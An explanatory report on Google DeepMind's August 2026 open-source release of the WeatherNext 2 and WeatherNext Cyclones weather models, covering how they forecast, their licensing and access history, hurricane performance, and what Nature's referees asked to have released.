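# Google DeepMind's August 2026 open-source release of WeatherNext: contents, licence and requirements

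## What WeatherNext is and what it takes to run an AI weather model

WeatherNext is a family of AI weather models developed by Google DeepMind and Google Research. On 6 August 2026, Google DeepMind published the code and trained weights (the numbers a model learned in training) for two of them. WeatherNext 2 forecasts global weather, and WeatherNext Cyclones, a close relative, also predicts the track, strength and wind extent of tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic). The announcement, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), included a small version that runs in a free online notebook. The accompanying paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* the same day.

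### Sixty steps of six hours

A model of this kind works on a numerical snapshot of the atmosphere. For the full-size WeatherNext models, the snapshot is a grid with a point every 0.25° of latitude and longitude, or about 28 km at the equator. Each point has values for six surface quantities, such as air temperature at two metres, sea-level pressure and rainfall. It also has values for six other quantities, including wind, temperature and humidity, at each of 13 pressure levels up through the atmosphere. That makes 84 values at each of about a million points, or about 87 million numbers.

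The network takes two snapshots six hours apart, say midnight and 6 a.m., along with fixed maps of land and terrain, the local time of day and the time of year. It then predicts the snapshot for noon. To get 6 p.m., the program runs the same network again on the 6 a.m. snapshot and the predicted noon snapshot. Sixty rounds produce a 15-day forecast. From the third round on, both input snapshots are the network's own predictions. The network also predicts rainfall but never takes it as input.

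Even the 87 million numbers in one snapshot describe the atmosphere only in part, as Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) point out in *GenCast*, the paper on an earlier Google DeepMind model. They found that using two snapshots, the current state and the previous one, worked better in practice.

The network learned to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from records of past weather. Lang and Magnusson describe the general method in the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A model is trained to predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from an earlier one, then makes a forecast by running repeatedly on its own predictions. Small errors can build up this way, so the last stages of WeatherNext's training ran the network on its own predictions for up to eight steps, or two days, and corrected it on the whole run. Training never directly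 covered the rest of a 15-day forecast.

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and approximately solves the equations of fluid motion for each cell, one time step after another. At useful resolution, this takes a supercomputer. ECMWF's supercomputer has four complexes, each with 1,920 nodes for parallel work (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*). A trained network takes far less time and energy to run. ECMWF put its own AI ensemble into service in July 2025 and reported that it ran over ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy, though its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025).

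A WeatherNext model can run on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip, rather than a building-sized supercomputer (Hunt, 2026), but its forecast still depends on a supercomputer having run first. The model starts from two analyses, which are best estimates of the state of the atmosphere at a given time. Weather centres produce analyses by data assimilation, which combines recent observations with an earlier physics-based forecast. WeatherNext does no data assimilation itself and uses ECMWF's analyses. In *Ask a Scientist*, Hunt's interview on Google's blog, Google DeepMind scientist Ferran Alet divides the work in much the same way, crediting physics models with the past and present and AI with the future.

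### An ensemble from 32 random numbers

A single forecast doesn't show how reliable it is. Small errors in the starting state grow, so weather centres run many forecasts from the same starting time. This set is called an ensemble, each forecast in it is a member, and the spread among the members shows the uncertainty. If a storm comes ashore in 15 of 50 members, a forecaster can put the chance of landfall at roughly 30%.

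The first learned models were badly suited to this. Their designers trained them to minimise squared error, and Lang and Magnusson explain that such models tend to produce overly smooth fields. If a storm may pass either north or south of an island, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is close to the average of the two, a weak storm spread over both paths. A model like GraphCast, Google DeepMind's first open weather model, also always gives the same output for the same input, so any spread between forecasts has to come from changing the starting state.

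GenCast, a diffusion model, got its variety from noise in the forecast field. Each step begins with random noise, which the network gradually refines into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Price and colleagues used 20 refinements per step. All but the last called the network twice, so advancing the forecast by 12 hours took 39 passes. A 15-day forecast took 1,170 passes.

WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones put the randomness inside the network. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, call the design a functional generative network. Before each six-hour step, the program draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve. These numbers set how far each of the network's many normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it, stretches and shifts its signal. Each draw in effect makes a slightly different network,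 which turns the same two snapshots into a slightly different, complete picture of the world's weather six hours later. Each step takes one pass through the network, so a 15-day member needs 60 passes, each with a fresh draw. The next member repeats the process with other numbers. The newer network is about three times the size of GenCast's, so the speedup is smaller than the reduction in passes, but it is still about eightfold.

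Random numbers alone would only add junk. What makes the spread meaningful is the way training scores it. The network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from each start, and training compares both with what happened, y, at every place and for every variable:

score = ½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. If the true temperature was 20 °C, two forecasts of 18 °C score 2. Forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C are also off by 2 °C on average, but they score 0 because the formula subtracts half the gap between them. Adding too much spread does not improve the score, since forecasts scattered too widely will often land far out on the same side of the truth. Over many cases, a network scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

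Because the score treats each place separately, a network could do well at every point and still produce maps that no real atmosphere would. Alet and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the score alone does not guarantee realistic maps. They speculate that the maps are realistic because the whole globe shares the same 32 numbers. These would be far too few to vary each place independently, so the easiest way to score well everywhere would be to learn how places vary together. To test the maps, they scored averages and maxima over patches from 120 km to 3,828 km across, and the new design beat GenCast in at least 99% of the comparisons. However, faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh can appear in humidity high in the atmosphere.

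The draws represent chance in the weather. To account for the separate uncertainty about whether training found the right network, Google DeepMind trained four networks from different random starting points and divides the ensemble members among them. For the live 50-member ensemble, each network produces 16 members, and the system keeps 50 of the 64, split as evenly as possible. For the 1,000-member ensemble, new in 2026, each network produces another 240, and the system cuts the total from 1,024 to 1,000. The extra members help capture rare outcomes, since an outcome with a one-in-200 chance will be absent from most ensembles of 50 but will appear about five times in 1,000 members.

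With this design, one pair of analyses is enough to run an ensemble of any size. In the recipe on Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the page for an outside developer's conversion of the model, every member starts from the same input, and only the draws and the choice of network differ.

### What a release can contain

A weather model has several parts, and a publisher can release some and withhold others.

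| Part | What it is | What a user has with this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The program that lays out the network and runs a step | A network of the right shape that has learned nothing |
| Weights | About 180 million learned numbers for each full-size network | A file that does nothing without matching code |
| Normalisation statistics | The typical level and variation of each variable | A conversion table between physical units and the network's own scale |
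| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights to fit past weather | A method for making new weights, given data and chips |
| Training data | Decades of past analyses and storm records | A record of past weather |
| Live input data | The two most recent analyses | The present state of the atmosphere, with no forecast |
| Finished forecasts | The maps and numbers a run produces | A forecast to read, and no means of making another |

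The program uses normalisation statistics to rescale every variable before it enters the network, because air temperature in kelvin runs to the hundreds while specific humidity is a few thousandths. (These statistics are separate from the normalisation layers that receive the random draws.) The network's output is also in rescaled units, and for most variables it is a change from the latest snapshot. To get a temperature or a pressure, the program multiplies that change by the right factor and adds it to the snapshot. Without the statistics, someone with the code and weights would get 87 million numbers in no usable unit.

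During the *Nature* review, Google DeepMind supplied part of its code with a demonstration notebook. One referee, whose report is in the *Peer Review File* (2026), ran the notebook without trouble but noted that the material included neither the network's architecture nor its weights. Without them, the code could not produce a forecast. Google lists model code, pretrained weights, demonstration notebooks and sample data for the public release.

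Suppose a national weather agency wants to make its own forecast of a cyclone two days off its coast. Finished forecasts are the easiest to get. Google offers WeatherNext 2's output as a dataset, and Open-Meteo, a weather data service, distributes a 64-member ensemble from the same model in six-hour steps out to 360 hours. The agency can read and map these forecasts, but with finished forecasts alone it cannot start a run from an analysis it prefers or generate 1,000 members instead of the 64 supplied.

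The agency downloads the code, the weights and the normalisation statistics, then runs the model on the sample data, which confirms that the installation works. But the samples cover past dates. To forecast tonight's storm, the agency needs the two latest analyses within hours, from a centre that does data assimilation.

Running WeatherNext Cyclones gives an agency a global forecast but not a storm track. The model produces maps. One shows where a cyclone probably exists, and others give the wind speed, pressure and wind extent that a cyclone at each point would have. A separate program, the tracker, follows the storm from map to map and records its positions. Hugging Face hosts the weights, but the conversion there omits the tracker, so an agency that downloaded the model from that page would also need the tracker from Google DeepMind's original code. The tracker also needs the storm's starting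 position. In tests on past storms, Alet and colleagues took that position from IBTrACS, the international archive of cyclone records. The archive is not available in real time, so their live system uses TCVitals, a source of current storm observations.

If the forecasts prove weak around the agency's own islands, it may want to retrain the model on local records. It would also need the training code, a large body of past analyses and storm records, and many more chips than a forecast takes. Even then, training can produce a bad network from the same code and data that produced a good one. While developing the method, Google DeepMind's researchers examined forecasts for 2022, the year they had set aside for checking, and found that one of their trained networks produced a number of unstable forecasts. They discarded that network and trained a replacement from a different random start.

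## Access from 2023 to mid-2026: research code, Google products and partner agencies

Before 6 August 2026, the public could not download WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones. In 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind released the weights of its two older WeatherNext models for non-commercial use. From 2025, Google did not release the weights of its newer models but offered their output as datasets, forecasts run on request on its own servers, weather in its consumer apps, and live cyclone forecasts for the public and a few weather agencies.

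### GraphCast and GenCast

GraphCast and GenCast share one public repository on GitHub. Google DeepMind tagged a first version on 20 September 2023 and a second on 9 October 2024. According to Google DeepMind's timeline, the GraphCast paper came out in November 2023 and the GenCast paper in December 2024.

Users got the model code, the weights, the normalisation statistics, sample data, demonstration notebooks and training code. The weights came as seven checkpoints, each a saved file from one training run. Users had to fetch the full training data themselves, and Google DeepMind pointed them to WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark with ready-made copies of two ECMWF datasets: ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and HRES-fc0, the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution operational forecast.

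| Checkpoint | Grid | Pressure levels | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 37 | ERA5, 1979–2017 |
| GraphCast_small | 1° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2015 |
| GraphCast_operational | 0.25° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2017, then HRES, 2016–2021 |
| GenCast 0p25deg <2019 | 0.25° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2018 |
| GenCast 0p25deg Operational <2022 | 0.25° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2018, then HRES-fc0, 2016–2021 |
| GenCast 1p0deg <2019 | 1° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2018 |
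| GenCast 1p0deg Mini <2019 | 1° | 13 | ERA5, 1979–2018 |

The year in each GenCast name is the first year outside the training data. This matters for testing, because a network will look better than it is when tested on weather from its training data.

The two operational checkpoints were the ones to use for live forecasts, partly because of how rainfall is handled. The main GraphCast model takes rainfall as an input, but HRES-fc0 doesn't provide it. Alet and colleagues explain that rainfall in HRES-fc0 is a running total, which is zero when the forecast begins. GraphCast_operational doesn't need rainfall as an input.

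GenCast Mini was small enough to run in a free notebook on Colab, Google's online service for running code. Google DeepMind offered it for low-cost demonstrations and warned that its performance was reasonable but not representative of the other three GenCast models. Those larger models needed a rented TPU or, with a change to one part of the network, a GPU (the more common type of AI chip).

The code was released under the Apache License 2.0, which allows commercial use. The weights had a stricter Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Users had to credit the source, could not use the weights commercially, and had to share any adaptations under the same licence. These terms appear in the 2023 instructions, kept in an outside developer's copy of the repository, GitHub's *GraphCast*. They also appear in Ecosyste.ms' *GraphCast*, a record in an index of open-source projects last synced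 on 14 June 2026, less than two months before the new release. By September 2026, Google listed both models' weights under CC BY 4.0, which requires only credit.

Under the original terms, a private forecasting company could take the code, train its own network and sell the results, but it could not use Google DeepMind's weights in a paid service. The share-alike condition also applied to models adapted from the weights. For example, csubich's *graphcast_amse* repository on Hugging Face offers versions of GraphCast_operational retrained with a different error score, which is meant to avoid penalising a slightly misplaced storm twice. These versions carry the same non-commercial, share-alike licence as the original.

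*Experimental Global Environmental eMuLator (GDPS-GEML) data in GRIB2 format*, from Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC), describes a forecast model based on the 0.25°, 13-level version of GraphCast released in 2023. ECCC trained the model on ERA5 and on operational analyses up to 2021, and published the recalculated weights. It runs the model twice a day to forecast ten days ahead, and still calls the product experimental.

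### Finished forecasts as data

By June 2025, Google was also offering the models' forecasts as datasets called WeatherNext Graph (for GraphCast) and WeatherNext Gen (for GenCast). Google added WeatherNext 2 in November 2025.

Users could get the data from three places. Earth Engine is Google's service for analysing satellite images and other maps. BigQuery is a database that users search with written queries. Cloud Storage holds the raw files in Zarr, a format that splits a huge array into pieces so that users can fetch only some of them. Splitting helps because one WeatherNext 2 run contains about 340 billion numbers (64 members × 60 time steps × 86 layers × about a million grid points).

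Applicants filled in a request form. Google said in September 2026, on a page about the successor model WeatherNext 3, that anyone with a Google account could apply, including students and people without a paid Google Cloud contract. Approval typically took five to seven business days and covered all three services.

Of the 86 layers, 84 are the values in the model's own snapshots (temperature, wind, humidity, rainfall and so on), and the other two are components of wind at 100 metres. The 100-metre wind is useful for wind power, but the version of WeatherNext Cyclones in the *Nature* paper does not predict it. None of the layers gives a cyclone's track or the extent of its winds, so the public had to go to Weather Lab for those.

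The forecasts keep the model's 0.25° grid, six-hour steps and 15-day range, and the archive goes back to the start of 2022. New runs start from midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. UTC. Google released each one about seven and a half hours later, usually within 15 minutes of schedule but sometimes off by an hour or more. The midnight run therefore arrived at about 7.30 a.m., when its first six-hour step was already in the past. It remained the newest forecast until the next run arrived at about 1.30 p.m., by which time it was more than 13 hours old. The network can account for little of this delay, because it needs about a minute per member and can produce the members in parallel.

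Google did not charge for the data. It reserved the right to start, with at least one month's written notice.

The terms of use depended on the time the data described. Under Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), data for times more than 48 hours in the past came under CC BY 4.0, so users could do almost anything with it, including sell it, if they gave credit. Stricter terms covered data for the last 48 hours and the future. On that wording, the last day of a 15-day forecast came under CC BY 4.0 about 17 days after the run began. By September 2026, Google had shortened the 48-hour period to one hour.

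The stricter terms covered the period that matters for warnings, before the weather arrives. They allowed any internal use. Users could also publish a product made from the live data if it served a purpose the data alone could not and nobody could easily recover the data from it. For example, an electricity company could publish an estimate of tomorrow's wind power, but a website could not publish the wind maps themselves. Recolouring a map, cropping it to one region or adjusting every value by a fixed percentage did not count as making something new. If a customer could recover the data from a product, its maker could supply that product only to identified recipients, for their own internal use.

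Residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Crimea, and the Russian-backed Donetsk and Luhansk "republics" also could not accept Google's terms, and nobody could make the live data available there. Japan's exclusion is surprising because Google DeepMind was working with the University of Tokyo and a Japanese weather company at the time. These partners presumably had separate agreements.

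Dependence on Google was probably the more serious problem for a weather agency. Google could change or discontinue the live data at its own discretion, and promised only to try to give reasonable notice. If Google ended a user's rights, the user had to delete the data and stop using anything built on it. Google capped its total liability at $500. Anyone who published findings from the live data had to add a notice that it was "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use".

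### WeatherNext 2 on Google's servers

In November 2025, Google also announced in *WeatherNext 2* an early access programme for running the model on Vertex AI, its cloud service for machine learning. Approved customers could run the model themselves instead of using a dataset, which gives every user the same forecast. Later instructions use the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform for the service.

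Customers had to apply, and Google added those it approved to an allowlist. Google said in its January 2026 notes, *WeatherNext2 Initial Updates* on GitHub, that it would give price details only after approval. Users also paid for the chips and storage they used. They needed Nvidia A100 or H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. New projects started with no allowance for these GPUs, so customers had to request one.

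Google's *Working with the model on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* sets out what a customer could change:

- The number of members. The service uses one GPU per member, so the default ensemble of 64 needs 64 of them to run all at once. If the allowance is too small, some jobs can fail and leave the ensemble incomplete.
- The length of the forecast, in hours.
- The network. A customer could pick one of WeatherNext 2's four networks or run them all.
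- The time step. Customers could ask for hourly output as well as the usual six-hourly output, though Google offered only 13 variables by the hour. Wind, temperature and pressure near the surface were among them. Rainfall was not.
- The starting data. A customer could replace the default ECMWF analysis with a file of its own.

With the last of these, a national agency could start the model from its own analysis or from that of the US Global Forecast System (GFS), and see how much the forecast changed. It could also run the model on dates as far back as January 2024 and compare the results with what happened.

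Customers could run the model but could not obtain the network itself. The notebook that dpanigra (2026) added to Google's public samples in January starts a ready-made software package from a registry labelled "restricted". The customer sends settings and starting data and gets back forecast files. Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* bars customers from reverse engineering the model or extracting any part of it. Customers also needed Google's authorisation to retrain it on local records.

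Customers also could not use the service or its forecasts to develop a competing product, or to create or improve a similar model. Google's archive of past WeatherNext 2 forecasts was under CC BY 4.0, so a rival could train a network on the archive, but not on forecasts it had paid to generate with the same model on Google's servers.

### Search, Maps and Weather Lab

Most people who used WeatherNext in this period probably did so through Google products, without knowing its name. Google added MetNet-3, a regional AI model that predicts rain up to 12 hours ahead, to Search in November 2023. It later added a global rain model to Search and Pixel Weather, the weather app on its phones. In November 2025, Google announced that WeatherNext technology had improved the forecasts in Search, Pixel Weather, its Gemini assistant and Google Maps Platform's Weather API, which other companies' apps can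 use to request forecasts. Google Maps was to follow within weeks.

Google said it had upgraded these forecasts by "incorporating WeatherNext technology". That wording leaves unclear how much of a given forecast comes from WeatherNext 2, so the consumer products are a poor guide to how well the model itself performs.

Google DeepMind and Google Research opened the Weather Lab website as a public preview on 12 June 2025 (Google DeepMind, *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI*, 2025). Visitors could see live forecasts from WeatherNext Graph, WeatherNext Gen and a new experimental cyclone model, next to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The new model generated 50 possible scenarios up to 15 days ahead, predicting whether a cyclone would form and its path, strength, size and shape.

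The site also had more than two years of past cyclone predictions to download, so outside researchers could score the models against real storms in every ocean basin and check Google DeepMind's own figures. For storms of 2023 and 2024 in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, Google DeepMind reported that the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. That made them about as accurate as the ensemble's three-and-a-half-day forecasts.

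Researchers could check archived predictions like this, but they had no public way to run the cyclone model themselves until August 2026, so they could not test it on storms outside the archive or with different starting data.

Live tracks on Weather Lab had the same terms as the live datasets, including the excluded countries and the limits on republishing. Google DeepMind told visitors that the site was a research tool and that its forecasts were not official warnings.

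### The Hurricane Center and the Met Office

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues forecasts and warnings for the Atlantic and the East Pacific, had closer access. Google DeepMind said in its June 2025 announcement that NHC forecasters were already seeing live predictions from its experimental models, alongside physics-based models and observations. Google described its live forecasts as not approved for real-world use in terms it had last revised nine days before the announcement.

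The Center's interest was fairly new. Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, published that August, says that forecasters had not fully trusted its earlier models. GraphCast and GenCast, which were built for general weather, had shown promise in predicting storms' tracks but predicted their strength poorly. The new model was also trained on cyclone records, so it could predict strength directly.

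Before the 2025 season, a team led by Kate Musgrave at Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) evaluated the new model. The team found it at least as skilful as the best operational models at forecasting both track and intensity. Musgrave wanted that season's live forecasts to confirm the result.

At the Center, the forecasts went into an experimental version of AWIPS, the software that US government forecasters use to display weather data. A screenshot from the season, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, shows Google DeepMind's ensemble for Tropical Storm Gabrielle alongside the US government's AI ensemble. Hogsett described 2025 as a season of experimentation that began with thorough checks of the new tools. The forecasters used Google's model as one source of guidance among several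 and wrote the official forecast themselves.

Google DeepMind upgraded its storm tracker on 25 September 2025, with about two months of the Atlantic season left. Figures for the whole season therefore combine forecasts from before and after the upgrade, and anyone comparing them with results from the downloadable version needs to know which tracker produced them.

Less information is available about the UK Met Office's access. In June 2025, Google DeepMind named it among the organisations helping to improve the models, along with the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company Weathernews. Two Met Office scientists, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, are co-authors of the *Nature* paper. In its announcements of June 2025 and August 2026, Google DeepMind did not mention a live feed to the Met Office like the one to the Hurricane Center, but Met Office forecasters could view Weather Lab like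 anyone else.

### Hurricane Melissa

The best-known use of the live forecasts was for Tropical Storm Melissa, on which the Hurricane Center issued its first advisory on 21 October 2025. Five days before the storm hit Jamaica, the Center predicted that it would strengthen rapidly to Category 4, the second-highest level. Four days before landfall, the Center predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica. That track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 km), according to slides on the storm from NOAA, the Center's parent agency.

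In its August 2026 announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that its model had predicted both the rapid strengthening and the landfall in Jamaica, and that these predictions had enabled the Center to warn people in advance.

The slides support the claim about the track. Google DeepMind's model, labelled GDMI in the Center's charts, predicted Melissa's path considerably more accurately than any other individual model, and about as well as the official forecast or slightly better. The official forecast was itself unusually good, with an average five-day track error about half that of the previous five years.

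It is harder to establish whether the model made the early warning possible. The official forecast and the model were about equally accurate, which could be because forecasters relied heavily on the model or because they reached much the same answer from other evidence. Determining which would require the forecasters' own account of what they relied on, or a reconstruction of what they would have predicted without the model.

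Over the whole 2025 Atlantic season, GDMI had the lowest track error, ahead of the other common models and the Center's official forecast, according to a chart by the hurricane scientist James Franklin published by Michigan Public (2025). For Humberto, in September, however, The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* credits both Google DeepMind's ensemble and the US government's GFS with good track forecasts. On strength, it puts Google's model alongside HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model, and forecasts that combine several models.

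The first figures for the season were preliminary, with the full report due the following spring (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*). Several of the people who assessed the model, including Franklin, Musgrave, Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper with Google DeepMind, so much of the expert praise for the model in 2025 came from people involved in the project. This is no reason to doubt the track errors, which anyone with the forecasts and the storms' recorded positions can recalculate.

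## What the Nature referees asked for and what Google promised

*Nature* sent the paper on WeatherNext Cyclones to five referees and later published their reports and the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*. The first submission included only part of the code. The journal's editor and four of the referees raised this, and the authors promised a public release in response.

The authors first submitted the model as CycloneCast. In the revised paper, they renamed it WeatherNext Cyclones to make its link to WeatherNext 2 clear, and because it forecasts general weather as well as cyclones. Referee 3 had asked whether "CycloneCast" also covered extratropical cyclones, the storms of the middle latitudes, and pointed out in the second round that the new name raised the same question. The authors then added a note that IBTrACS includes such storms only when a tropical cyclone turns into one.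 Referee 3 also called the live version on Weather Lab FNV. According to the model page on Hugging Face, the public knew that version as FNV3 in 2025, and GDMI was the Hurricane Center's post-processed version of it.

### The code in the first submission

The referees of the first submission received high-level code for using the network, processing the storm records and tracking cyclones. Referee 1 found it helpful for understanding those steps but too general to explain the network's architecture or training.

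Referee 2 wrote that nobody could run the code on its own, and that it lacked a list of the Python packages it needed, a description of the hardware and software, and sufficient instructions. The referee suggested that the authors upload a version of CycloneCast small enough to run, or at least some of its predicted weather maps, so that referees could try the tracker themselves.

Referee 5 judged the same code sufficient. It was well documented but not the complete model, and the referee thought someone could conceivably combine it with the public GraphCast repository to train and run a version of CycloneCast.

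Referee 5 was probably right that a skilled group could rebuild the network. The GraphCast repository also contains the code for GenCast, and Alet and colleagues describe the new architecture as very similar to GenCast's. They increased the main processing layers from 16 to 24 and the width of each layer from 512 to 768. They also removed the noisy draft forecast that GenCast takes as input and simplified the step that moves information from the map grid to the network's internal mesh.

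But someone working from the first submission would have had to guess at some of this. Referee 3 complained that it lacked the exact architecture, the number of parameters, the hardware and the training time, and the authors added all four in the revision. A rebuilt network would also have learned nothing yet. The authors told Referee 3 that training each of the four networks took about four days and 560 TPU-days of computing, which works out at roughly 140 chips running at once. (In their reply to Referee 1, they gave the same 560 TPU-days without making clear whether it covered one network or all four.)

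### The request for training and evaluation code

Referee 3 asked whether the authors planned to release the code for training and evaluating the model. The referee feared that without a release, the code would stay within the Hurricane Center and DeepMind communities, which would hold back regional forecasting centres elsewhere.

Those centres arguably had the most to gain, because HAFS, the US government's specialised hurricane model, runs operationally only in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, while WeatherNext Cyclones covers every ocean basin.

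Alet and colleagues trained the model on wind speeds from US agencies, which average the wind over one minute. Some other agencies average over ten, so a centre that issues warnings in ten-minute winds would have to convert the model's output or retrain the model on its own records. The authors told Referee 3 that several agencies had already asked about the reliance on US values.

Training code would also let outsiders investigate questions the authors left open during the review. To train the network, the authors turn each storm record into maps, and a distance of 120 km sets the size of the patch that marks a storm. When Referee 3 asked them to test other distances, they replied that the patch covers several grid cells but is small enough that two storms' patches don't overlap. They ran no test, because each new value would have required retraining the network, which takes a lot of computing.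 Referee 1 asked how the ensemble would perform with fewer than four networks. The authors replied that they had informally tried more than four and seen no significant gain, but they did not report a test with fewer.

The case for evaluation code, though less obvious, is that comparing a forecast with what happened involves choices that change the results. For example, IBTrACS often has no figure for how far winds of a given strength extended from a storm's centre. Sometimes the data is missing, and sometimes the storm had no winds that strong, so the right value is zero.

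The authors had skipped these blanks in their first submission. In their reply, they compared two other methods. The first, which the Hurricane Center uses, scores the extent of winds of a given strength only when the storm reached that strength. The second fills in zeros where the storm's top wind speed shows that they belong. For winds of 64 knots (hurricane strength) one day ahead, the first method left 247 cases to score and the second left 743. The authors chose the first method and moved the main comparison to 34-knot winds, which gave them more cases. They say they decided this before seeing the results. WeatherNext Cyclones did better than the other models at almost every range under both methods, so the choice did not change the main finding. However, anyone reproducing the published errors would need to know exactly which cases to count.

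The authors did not promise to release the evaluation code. They answered Referee 3 by pointing to their general statement on code, which covers running and training the model, and described the evaluation in more detail in the supplement.

### The two-step answer

In that general statement, the authors said that during the review they would give the referees the complete code for turning storm records into maps and for tracking cyclones, along with the pieces the referees already had and a link to the public GraphCast repository. On publication, they would release the full inference code, which runs forecasts, and a minimal training pipeline. They also committed to releasing the weights.

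They gave several reasons for not handing over everything at once. One was that the model had already performed well in live use. They wrote that earlier AI weather papers relied solely on tests against reconstructions of past weather, whereas their model had run live on Weather Lab and influenced the Hurricane Center's forecasts. Live results are good evidence of accuracy because nobody can tune a forecast to a storm that has not happened yet. Referee 3 had independently evaluated the live forecasts and found that they predicted strength and rapid intensification better than existing models did.

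However, a good live record does not let anyone else reproduce the model, and much of the 2025 record predates the September tracker upgrade. The old tracker estimated a storm's strength and wind extent by averaging values from the maps around its centre. The new one, used in the paper, takes the values at the centre itself. Alet and colleagues ran both on the same network's output and found that the new tracker noticeably improved forecasts of strength and greatly improved forecasts of wind extent. The tracker's large effect on the results supports the decision to give the referees its code first.

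The authors also wrote that referees could check the model's performance through a "public Vertex AI API". The word "public" overstated the access, because the API was in an early access programme that required Google's approval. An anonymous referee would have had to apply to the company whose paper they were reviewing.

An approved referee would also have found a different model from the paper's, because Google offers only WeatherNext 2 on Vertex AI, without the cyclone outputs. Its general weather forecasts are a fair substitute, because Alet and colleagues found that adding cyclone training barely changed them. A referee could also have roughly checked the predicted tracks by running an ordinary storm tracker on those forecasts. But the paper's largest advance was in forecasting a storm's strength, and referees could not use the service to test the cyclone outputs behind it.

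The authors' next reason was that training depended on TPUs and needed far more computing than earlier models, so referees could not realistically repeat it. That is true, but Referee 2 had asked for a version to run. A forecast needs only one TPU, and GenCast and the cloud version of WeatherNext 2 could already run on GPUs. The need for TPUs therefore does little to explain why the referees could not have the weights and the code to run them.

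The most convincing reason was that Google DeepMind had rewritten the network code internally. The authors said the new code did nearly the same thing as GenCast's public code but was easier to extend. Preparing it for release was taking a lot of time, they said, and they wanted to do that work during the review. This could also explain a delay to the weights, which are useless without matching code. Still, the authors could perhaps have given the referees a rougher, confidential copy. Without one, the referees had to trust the authors' claim that the two versions of the network were nearly the same.

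### The second round

In the second round, Referee 3 ran the demonstration notebook successfully but found the architecture and weights missing. The referee had also received tools for tracking storms and handling data, and a wrapper class that runs the network but does not contain it. The run showed that those tools worked, but Referee 3 wrote that the missing parts would be important for reproducing the work.

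The other referees did not press the point. Referee 2 was pleased with the plan and hoped the full release would come soon, and Referee 5 still considered the code sufficient. *Nature* therefore accepted the paper on the promise of a full release, and no referee reported running the full model.

The authors do not answer Referee 3's remark about the missing parts in their published reply. They may have done so elsewhere, since the second reply in the file begins at section 2, and the statement on code was in section 1 of the first reply.

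The authors did respond to a related request from Referee 3, who asked them to state what hardware was required for the ensembles of up to 1,000 members mentioned in the abstract, so as not to mislead readers without access to it. They answered that generating such an ensemble took about 20 minutes on 256 TPU v5p chips. They also added an evaluation of a smaller model with a 1° grid for more widely available hardware, much like what Referee 2 had requested in the first round. In the supplement they call this model WN-C Mini and say that they are releasing it too.

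### What the authors promised

The authors did not say which licence they would use or how much a "minimal" training pipeline would include, although the full training has six stages. In one place they promised the code "upon publication", but in another they promised both the code and the weights "upon acceptance", which comes earlier. Google DeepMind released the weights on publication day, so the weights were late by the stricter wording.

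The release can be checked against these commitments:

- The full inference code, including the network architecture that Referee 3 found missing.
- A minimal training pipeline.
- The trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones.
- The code for turning storm records into maps and for tracking cyclones. The referees received this during the review, and the authors' commitment to open-source the code implies a public release too.
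- The same standard of openness as GraphCast and GenCast, whose releases also included normalisation statistics, sample data and demonstration notebooks.
- The smaller 1° model, which the authors added to the paper during the second round.

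## The models and code published on 6 August 2026

Google DeepMind put the code and demonstration notebooks in a public GitHub repository, google-deepmind/weathernext, and the weights and sample data in a Google Cloud storage bucket. The release includes most of what had been promised to *Nature*, as well as WeatherNext 2, which had not been promised. However, Google's contents list does not include the promised training pipeline.

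### The checkpoints

The release has 18 new networks in six sets, alongside the older GraphCast and GenCast. In the new names, as in the GenCast names, the year after the "<" sign is the first year outside the training data.

| Checkpoint | Grid | Training data through | Separately trained networks | Learned numbers (parameters) in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `WeatherNext2_<2025_model1` to `model4` | 0.25° | 2024 | 4 | 183.8 million |
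| `WeatherNextCyclones_<2025_model1` to `model4` | 0.25° | 2024 | 4 | 183.8 million |
| `WeatherNextCyclones_<2024_model1` to `model4` | 0.25° | 2023 | 4 | 183.8 million |
| `WeatherNextCyclones_<2023_model1` to `model4` | 0.25° | 2022 | 4 | 183.8 million |
| `WeatherNextCyclones_Mini_<2024` | 1° | 2023 | 1 | 56.7 million |
| `WeatherNextCyclones_Mini_<2023` | 1° | 2022 | 1 | 56.7 million |
| GenCast 0p25deg Operational <2022 | 0.25° | 2021 | 1 | – |
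| GenCast 0p25deg <2019 | 0.25° | 2018 | 1 | – |
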